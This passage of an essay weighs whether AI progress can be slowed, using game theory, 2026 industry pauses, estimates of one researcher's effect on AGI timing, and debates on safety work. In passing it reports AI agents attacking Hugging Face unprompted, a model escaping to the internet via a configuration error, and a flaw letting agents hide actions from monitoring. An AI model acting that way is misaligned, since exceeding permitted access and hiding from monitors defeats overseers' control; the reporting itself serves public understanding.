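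The third case is the closest to what AI companies now propose. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The pause lasted about seven months and gave them time to write the rules, and the field then grew rapidly. But these were mostly university scientists funded by public grants, and Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI researchers would have to reach a similar agreement after companies had already raised hundreds of billions of dollars.

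None of these agreements stopped a technology that was both very profitable and militarily important. But they show that rivals sometimes hold back together, and that the result depends heavily on what they can check.

### The race as a game

In a simple game, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they have time to make their systems safe, and each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

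| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

The table gives the company's own payoffs. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, so slowing is better when

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Two companies that would each rather slow down together than win the race to AGI alone are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but will settle for a hare if they don't trust each other. The companies may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

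Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. The expected payoff of racing is then $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$, which is more than $4p$ for every possible $p$, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Much of the disagreement about AGI is therefore about how good it would be to build it alone. Borretti expects people to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so the winner of the race would gain very little. He argues that China can understand this as well as America can. Someone who expects the winner to control the technology and dominate the world would put the prize far above 5. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society can add to the pressure to be first.

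Coordination also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has two rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing down, there is an 81 per cent chance that both do. With four rivals, the chance that all four do falls to 66 per cent, just under the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt. This is the best reason to care whether Borretti is right to count only two companies at the frontier.

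Verification helps in the stag hunt by raising $p$. In the prisoner's dilemma, merely knowing that the rival has slowed down doesn't help, because racing pays better anyway. But fast detection can change the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs build up steadily over the course of the race, and a company that catches its rival cheating a third of the way through starts racing too. The cheat then gets

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 = 3,$$

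which is less than the 4 it would have got by cooperating. The company it cheated gets $\tfrac{4}{3}$ instead of nothing, and slowing becomes the better choice whenever $p > \tfrac{2}{5}$. This doesn't work if a lead of a few months gives permanent dominance, because by the time anyone notices the cheating it is too late to respond.

Penalties can work even without retaliation. If a regulator catches any company that races with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty worth $F$, racing in the prisoner's dilemma is worth $2 + 3p - qF$. Slowing is better when

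$$p > 2 - qF.$$

With a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of detection, $qF$ is 1 and racing is still advantageous. If the chance of detection rises above one half, slowing is best whatever the rival does. Neither a severe law that nobody can enforce nor perfect inspection without consequences changes the incentive to race.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 the companies began to say openly that they wanted to slow down together. Anthropic first offered to do so in June, if every rival did the same. A sceptical newsletter, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. According to Fudan University's summary, one such conditional proposal required laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification, since a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind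 without making anyone safer. In a stag hunt, such an offer helps by assuring rivals that they would not be slowing down alone, but it is worth little until somebody can check whether the others have slowed down.

The employees' letter that Roon signed, known as "Pacing the Frontier", came out in July. That month OpenAI's AI agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Mowshowitz wrote in August that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details.

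On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack, could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with roughly the same access as an employee, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

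Governments were less keen on a slowdown than the companies were. President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So the leaders of the two countries that matter most saw the race as worth winning, while the companies were saying they would rather not be in it. The American government did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios column that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

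The companies can't easily make an agreement without the government either. An agreement between competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Some people also oppose the proposed rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. He has an interest in selling more chips, but the laboratories may also have a financial interest in slowing down. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that if the laboratories weren't spending billions on an endless race, investors could more easily see how they would make a profit. If he is right, the laboratories' appeals look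 less altruistic, but an agreement would be more likely to last because it would save them money.

OpenAI has stopped some work. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

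OpenAI ended the September pause by resuming training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, said a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

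Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A leading company can therefore stop for a week despite competition. But OpenAI could decide when to start again, and it had strong commercial reasons to do so quickly.

### The November appeals

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said superintelligence was arriving but called it "lazy" to assume that it was inevitable and that the only task left was to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and repeated Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories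 to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of to AI that improves itself. Wang is better informed than most people who make this argument, but Meta has been behind the leaders, and a company that is behind gains more when everyone slows down.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested tracking models' intelligence by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, since a company could dispute every measurement.

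The same day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and for the power to block dangerous training and releases. He also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic would voluntarily start with 14 days. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

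These proposals supply some of what the race game calls for. Evaluators inside the companies would make cheating easier to detect, and a law would penalize it. So far Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, OpenAI has promised to, and no law exists. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can confirm the new one. The newsletter still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. That legal risk makes the prospectus better evidence of a delay than anything in the essay.

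### Has the date moved?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable as a claim about which company is ahead, but much weaker as a claim about when the field will reach AGI.

A model from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, suggests that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. According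 to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research will make up some of the delay, but far from all of it. He and Lifland may both be right, since Amodei is talking about Anthropic's next model and Lifland about when dangerous abilities arrive.

The waiting periods would cause more delay because they affect research directly. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027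 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they suggest that a modest rule kept for long enough would cause far more delay than a dramatic pause.

There is little sign so far that the year's pauses have slowed the field. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. Later that month, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and forecasters were moving their dates for AGI earlier. We can't know how fast the field would have moved without the pauses, but one company stopping for less than two weeks can't have delayed it by much more than two weeks.

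The year's events are modest evidence against the claim that nobody could slow AGI. Companies have shown that they can stop for a while on their own and that their leaders would welcome a common limit, but not yet that they can keep to such a limit when it becomes expensive.

### The argument against pausing

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

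In his September essay, Amodei says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, so working with them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Sharpe, drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, worries that if an early pause ends without solving anything, people will be less willing to agree to another. Both arguments become weaker as AI gets closer to the point where a pause would be most useful. Amodei himself describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

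Amodei's argument from benefits is harder to dismiss. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long delay would mean that many other families lose someone in the same way. Yudkowsky replies in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that we could still have these benefits later if we took the time to build the technology properly, whereas rushing would kill everyone. But people would die while they waited, so we have to compare the numbers of deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and AI could not save all of them. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of the people now alive, on average. Someone who expects that large a reduction should accept the delay even if AGI could cure everything, but someone who expects a reduction of only a hundredth of a point should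 not.

A lot depends on how much safer the extra time would make us. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

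Amodei's objection about China is the strongest part of his case, but it also complicates his own plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that any slowdown must not let China overtake America. He puts Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, but the "extra year or two" that he says would greatly reduce the risk is longer than that. Tighter limits on chip exports could lengthen America's lead, and Chinese companies might slow down anyway if they had fewer American advances to copy. If neither happens, America would lose its lead by taking the time Amodei wants, unless it persuaded China to slow down too.

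## How far can one person move the date?

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous AI by two or three days. One researcher who stops work would presumably delay it by less, but even a small delay would contradict Roon's statement that he had no control. Five guesses are enough to roughly estimate one researcher's effect.

### A formula for the delay

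Suppose that AGI is $T$ years away at the present rate of progress and that $R$ researchers are working towards it. One of them, who gets $m$ times as much done as the average, leaves the field for good. Colleagues, recruits and rivals make up a share $r$ of the work she would have done. The field then loses a fraction

$$x = \frac{m}{R}(1-r)$$

of its labour. Progress may slow by less than that, because it also depends on chips. Let $\lambda$ be the percentage by which progress slows when the field loses one per cent of its labour. If speed is proportional to labour raised to the power $\lambda$, the remaining work takes $T/(1-x)^{\lambda}$ years, which for small $x$ is about $T(1+\lambda x)$. So

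$$\text{delay} = T \times \lambda \times \frac{m}{R} \times (1-r).$$

Here are two illustrative cases. Every input is an assumption.

| | Large field | Small core |
|---|---|---|
| Years left, $T$ | 5 | 3 |
| Researchers, $R$ | 5,000 | 200 |
| Her output relative to the average, $m$ | 10 | 1 |
| Dependence of progress on labour, $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of her work that others make up, $r$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
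| **Delay** | **0.37 days** | **1.4 days** |

In the large field, a star who does the work of ten people would delay AGI by about nine hours. The small core is based on Simeon's claim that fewer than 200 people matter, and an average member of it would delay AGI by about 33 hours. If nobody made up any of her work and progress depended entirely on labour, the delay would be five and a half days. So Simeon could be right that any one of these people can move the date, but an average one would move it by less than a week. Even with no replacement and progress that depends entirely on labour, someone would have to be doing a quarter of the whole field's work to delay AGI by a year.

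A group can move the date much further than one person can. If half of the small core left and those who remained made up half of the lost work, the delay would be about five and a half months. The actual delay would probably be longer, because fewer people would be left to take over.

### What the inputs might be

Economists have studied $\lambda$ more than the other four inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard shortcut. A company that minimizes its costs will spend on researchers and chips until an extra dollar on either helps equally. The share of spending that goes to each then equals the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more of it. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If progress rises in proportion to effort, $\lambda$ is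 about a third, and the star's nine hours become six. $\lambda$ could be lower, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. The shortcut also assumes that companies know what their researchers are worth, because spending shares reflect only what companies believe.

How much a lost researcher matters also depends on whether a company can replace her with chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other and zero when it can't replace it at all. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but indistinguishable from zero when they counted how many experiments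 a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), had assumed a middle value of 1 in its growth model. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which of their estimates is right. They had only 27 data points, and they had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research computing to training computing in every year.

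$\lambda$ is low when researchers are waiting for chips, because losing one of them then barely slows progress, and high when chips sit idle for want of good ideas. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress. That points to a low $\lambda$, but they were imagining a future in which advanced AI helped with the research, when chips would probably be scarcer relative to labour than they are now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that $\lambda$ is low. Existing estimates of the returns to research come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

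There is no good count of $R$. The Information once reported 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, but both companies are much larger now. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They also note that headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and they ask companies to publish the split.

This growth matters because the formula holds $R$ constant. Suppose the workforce triples every year while progress stays steady. A researcher's share of the work falls to a third of its present size after one year and a ninth after two. Over five years, her contribution equals only about 0.9 years of work at her present share, which reduces the star's nine hours to about an hour and a half.

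Her output is no easier to measure. Some of OpenAI's top researchers earned more than $10 million a year, according to Fortune (2025), but companies pay partly to beat their rivals, so we can't infer $m$ from a salary. Fortune also reports that Google DeepMind was enforcing contracts that kept some departing researchers away from competitors for six to twelve months on full pay. A star who sits out a year and then joins a rival delays AGI by less than two hours, a fifth of the delay from leaving the field for five years.

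As for $r$, the studies of scientists who died or were dismissed suggest that a field makes up most of what it loses, but a department may not. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, where research depends on trust and on knowledge that people build by working together. If a departure makes her old colleagues less productive, $r$ could be quite low for a while, but over several years an $r$ of 0.8 seems more plausible than 0.2.

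### When AI does the research

AI has begun to do some of this work itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that its engineers' review of the code had become the new constraint. Anthropic also reports, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that in fifteen months AI systems went from reproducing about a fifth of the published results in one benchmark to reproducing nearly all of them.

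These figures don't measure how much faster research is going. Reproducing a paper is easier than choosing a question worth asking, and an engineer can merge a lot of code without improving a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Self-reported productivity gains are smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about four times in Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

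In the short run, each person may matter more as AI does more of the work. When one part of a job gets faster, the slow parts take up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law). Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, of which people must do 20, and AI learns to do the other 80 hours' work ten times faster. The project now takes 28 hours, and the human part accounts for 71 per cent of it instead of 20. Anyone who delays the human part therefore lengthens the project by a much larger proportion than before.

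Suppose AI then takes over 15 of the 20 human hours at the same speed. The project now takes 14.5 hours, and the human share falls to 34 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two opposing effects. Greater efficiency gets more research out of the same chips, which makes the remaining human work scarcer. Greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. One person's leverage could therefore rise for a time before falling to zero.

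Anthropic expects something like the first stage to continue. In a scenario that The Decoder summarises, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, with people still deciding the direction. If five such companies did all the research and AGI were two years away, each company's average employee would delay it by nine hours, with $\lambda$ and $r$ still at 0.5. The star in the large field would delay it by the same amount.

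Once AI can do all of the research, the absence of any one human researcher no longer affects the date. $T$ should therefore run only until that point, which may come well before AGI. AI doesn't seem to have reached it yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI could keep speeding up its own progress, with no growth in staff or chips, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, though they think it is rising.

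### What nine hours are worth

The star's resignation would delay AGI by 0.37 days, about a thousandth of a year. If a year's delay would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, and the resignation would save about 80,000.

But about 170,000 people die every day. If AGI would have prevented half of those deaths, the same delay would lead to about 31,000 more deaths. This holds even if the cures took ten years to develop after AGI arrived, because they would still arrive nine hours later.

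On these assumptions about deaths, a delay of any length saves lives overall only if each year of it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Whether a researcher should hope that her departure delays AGI depends on how much each year of delay would reduce that chance, which nobody knows.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whose interests we count. Someone who cares about the people who would never be born after an extinction will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who adopts a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how the outcome affects particular people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of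 catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. If he is right, a researcher who resigns today delays the development of AGI, when it would be better to delay its full deployment.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction even if it raises the risk each year for a while. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and a richer society would sacrifice more for safety. However, the result applies to speeding up every sector together. A researcher who leaves an AI company slows AI and leaves the rest of the economy roughly as it was, so the result doesn't show that leaving is harmful.

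The benefit is also less evenly spread than the arithmetic suggests. Nine extra hours will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Saving 80,000 expected lives out of 8 billion is equivalent to a one-in-100,000 chance of saving everybody. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether chances this small should count.

### Kagan's butcher and Budolfson's T-shirts

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. His problem is that many people can do great harm together although no one of them seems to make any difference. He takes the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't notice each sale, but orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. So 24 out of 25 purchases have no effect, and the other one leads to the suffering of 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't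 know where the count stands has a $\tfrac{1}{25}$ chance of triggering an order, and

$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1,$$

so on average each purchase does as much harm as if the butcher had ordered one chicken specially. More generally, if $n$ people's acts together do harm $B$ and good $g$, and one unknown act triggers the harm, the expected value of each act is $(g-B)/n$. This is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good. The chance of being pivotal shrinks as the group grows, but the harm at stake grows to match.

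Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the real chance is often far from $1/n$. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One extra sale could in principle cause him to print 5,000 more shirts, so by Kagan's reasoning we might expect each sale to cause him to print one more on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that he won't sell more than 18,000. If his sales vary around 15,000 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that a given customer triggers the larger print run is about one in 80 billion, so the expected effect of a sale is about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

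Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this. Shops throw meat away, wholesalers sell the surplus for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mostly on their land and the cost of feed. This slack absorbs small changes in demand. He argues that it doesn't have to be large as long as it is reliable.

Budolfson is right that $1/n$ needs evidence, but knowing more can also raise the chance of being pivotal. Kagan imagines a light in the shop that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order, so a customer who sees it is certain to be pivotal. When our uncertainty about other people's behaviour is large compared with the distance between thresholds, the average is close to Kagan's answer. Budolfson's answer is better when we know that the nearest threshold is far away. In the abstract of a later talk, he argues that even if newer models show that one vote or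 purchase often has an effect in some settings, they also show that it has almost none in others.

Expected value can't settle every such case either. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden points out that some collective problems have no trigger, and that the calculation fails in some triggering cases because they involve infinities. Anyone who puts an infinite value on humanity's future will face this problem with extinction.

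### The researcher who quits

An AI company has plenty of slack. Suppose a training run can't begin until a new data centre is ready, and our researcher's team would have finished its part three weeks before that. If the team takes a week longer without her, the run still starts on the same day. The company may also have many good applicants for her job.

But some part of the project always finishes last, and if everyone is waiting for one team, each day that team loses delays the whole project by a day. A researcher who doesn't know where the hold-ups are should use an average, which $\lambda$ and $r$ are meant to capture. Waiting for chips lowers $\lambda$ and a queue of applicants raises $r$, so someone who has already adjusted both shouldn't discount her effect again for slack. She may know enough about her own team to improve on the average, though. Her work probably has almost no effect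 on the date if her team spends its days waiting for computing time, while nine hours could be far too low an estimate if everyone is waiting for her.

Slack matters much less in the next step, from a delay to a safer outcome. Budolfson's customer can dismiss his own influence because he knows how many T-shirts Richard sells. Nobody knows to within a year when AGI will arrive or when researchers will have made it safe enough, so nobody can be confident that the two dates are too far apart for nine hours to matter. Kagan's reasoning therefore works fairly well here, and even a tiny chance of changing the outcome should be counted in full. The size of that chance still depends on the disputed estimate of what a year's delay would achieve.

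The estimates so far count only her own work. Geoffrey Irving thinks that when one person stops, others find it easier to stop too. If each departure led to an average of 0.5 more, and each of those led to 0.5 more in turn, the total effect would double. With an average of 0.9, it would be ten times as large, and the star's nine hours would become almost four days.

She could also try to change what her company does. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. An employee who made Anthropic one percentage point more likely to keep to the waits would cause an expected delay of nearly seven hours, about as much as the star causes by giving up her career. She might find it easier to influence the company if she stayed.

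## If AGI is coming anyway, is work on its risks pointless?

Someone who can hardly affect when AGI arrives may conclude that nothing she does about it matters. Philosophers were debating a similar inference more than two thousand years ago.

### The Idle Argument

Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC) describes what Greek philosophers called the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would never do anything. According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

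Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that some events are fated together. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

The argument also fails for people who don't believe in fate. Suppose recovery is worth 100 to the patient and the doctor's fee costs her 1. If she is going to recover, she is better off by 1 for not calling, and the same is true if she is going to die. So not calling seems best whatever happens. But this reasoning works only if what happens doesn't depend on the call. Let $p_c$ be her chance of recovery if she calls and $p_n$ her chance if she doesn't. Calling is better when

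$$100\,(p_c - p_n) > 1,$$

so the doctor is worth the fee if he raises her chance by more than one percentage point. The Idle Argument assumes that $p_c$ and $p_n$ are equal and gives no reason for it.

Roon thought the arrival of AGI didn't depend on him because other people would build it. For a single employee, he was probably close to right. But his reason covers only whether AGI arrives. Anyone who concludes from it that safety work is pointless needs a separate reason to think the work has no effect on safety.

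### What certainty about arrival leaves open

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, that leaves open how safe it is, who holds it and what rules apply. In fact, the more certain its arrival, the more safety work is worth. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI is

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{AGI}).$$

Suppose a research project would cut the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives from 20 per cent to 19. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving, the project reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If AGI is certain, the reduction is a full point. People who think AGI is inevitable therefore have much less reason to ignore its risks than people who think it will never come.

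The rules on AI are still open. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a political action committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres won all six races it spent money on in November 2026. Voters in ten states also answered ballot questions about data centres, and they backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 with complete counts. But the newsletter notes that companies can build in another state or country instead. A campaign against one data centre therefore has the same weakness as one researcher's resignation, and the newsletter suggests that preventing a catastrophe may require rules about how companies develop AI.

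Mowshowitz argued for continued effort. He said people should ask whether advancing a particular piece of work makes good outcomes more likely, a narrower question than whether anyone can stop AGI. Work might do this, for example, by improving our ability to understand and control AI faster than it improves what AI can do. He thought individuals could help steer towards better paths, and that he, Roon and many of his readers, though far from all, were in a position to improve the odds.

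Roon agreed that the research matters. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, Roon reminded people that "AI alignment research is vital". Mowshowitz was glad of the reminder but found it scary that it was needed. Roon's position is consistent, just as Chrysippus could believe in fate and still call a doctor. The reader of Mowshowitz's post who thought Roon was basically right also said that people able to work on a solution should keep going, because working on a problem usually makes solving it more likely.

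That is a reasonable presumption, but it doesn't show how much any one person adds.

### Are safety researchers replaceable too?

If others would do the same work in their place, capability researchers (those who make AI more powerful) do less harm than they appear to. But safety researchers may then be replaceable too, which would mean they do less good than they appear to.

Few people work on AI safety, so each person's share of the work is larger. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These numbers are rough, and partly guessed from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications. One commenter noticed that the author kept raising the figures for past years, and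 suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

Nobody has a comparably careful count of capability researchers, but staffing at the AI companies gives some idea of their number. In *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, Parmy Olson reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but didn't offer another, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The other 97 per cent include lawyers and salespeople, but capability researchers probably still outnumber safety researchers several times over.

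The gap may also be widening. The 2025 analysis estimated that the number of technical safety staff was growing by 21 per cent a year, and a commenter estimated that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. If the rates stay at 21 and 35 per cent, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers will fall by about 42 per cent in five years.

However, a small field can have plenty of applicants. The MATS programme pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Suppose the best applicant for its last place would do research worth 100 and the runner-up research worth 95. By accepting, the best applicant adds 5, or somewhat more if the runner-up finds useful work elsewhere. Someone who funds or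 supervises an extra place for the runner-up adds nearly 95.

The topic also matters, because losing one team makes little difference when many are working on the same problem. If only two teams are working on a problem, and each would produce half a solution on average, the formula for multiple discovery gives a 37 per cent chance that it goes unsolved. Losing one team raises that to 61 per cent. In the 2025 count, organisations classed under interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, had 122 staff. Those classed under AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, had 11. The count puts each organisation in one category, so it leaves out control research at places like Google DeepMind. Even so, an able newcomer would probably be harder to replace in control than in interpretability.

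### Does safety research speed up AI?

Mowshowitz granted that "all alignment work is likely to also be capabilities work". The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it to get AI to do what people want. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for the next models.

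A safety project can therefore do harm by bringing AGI forward. The amount of harm depends on how much extra time would reduce the risk. If a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, each day lost adds about 0.003 points to the risk. A project that directly cuts the risk by 0.01 points is then worth doing unless it brings AGI forward by more than about three and a half days. Few projects by one person would do that, since one researcher seems able to move the date very little, but a technique that makes every company's models much more profitable might.

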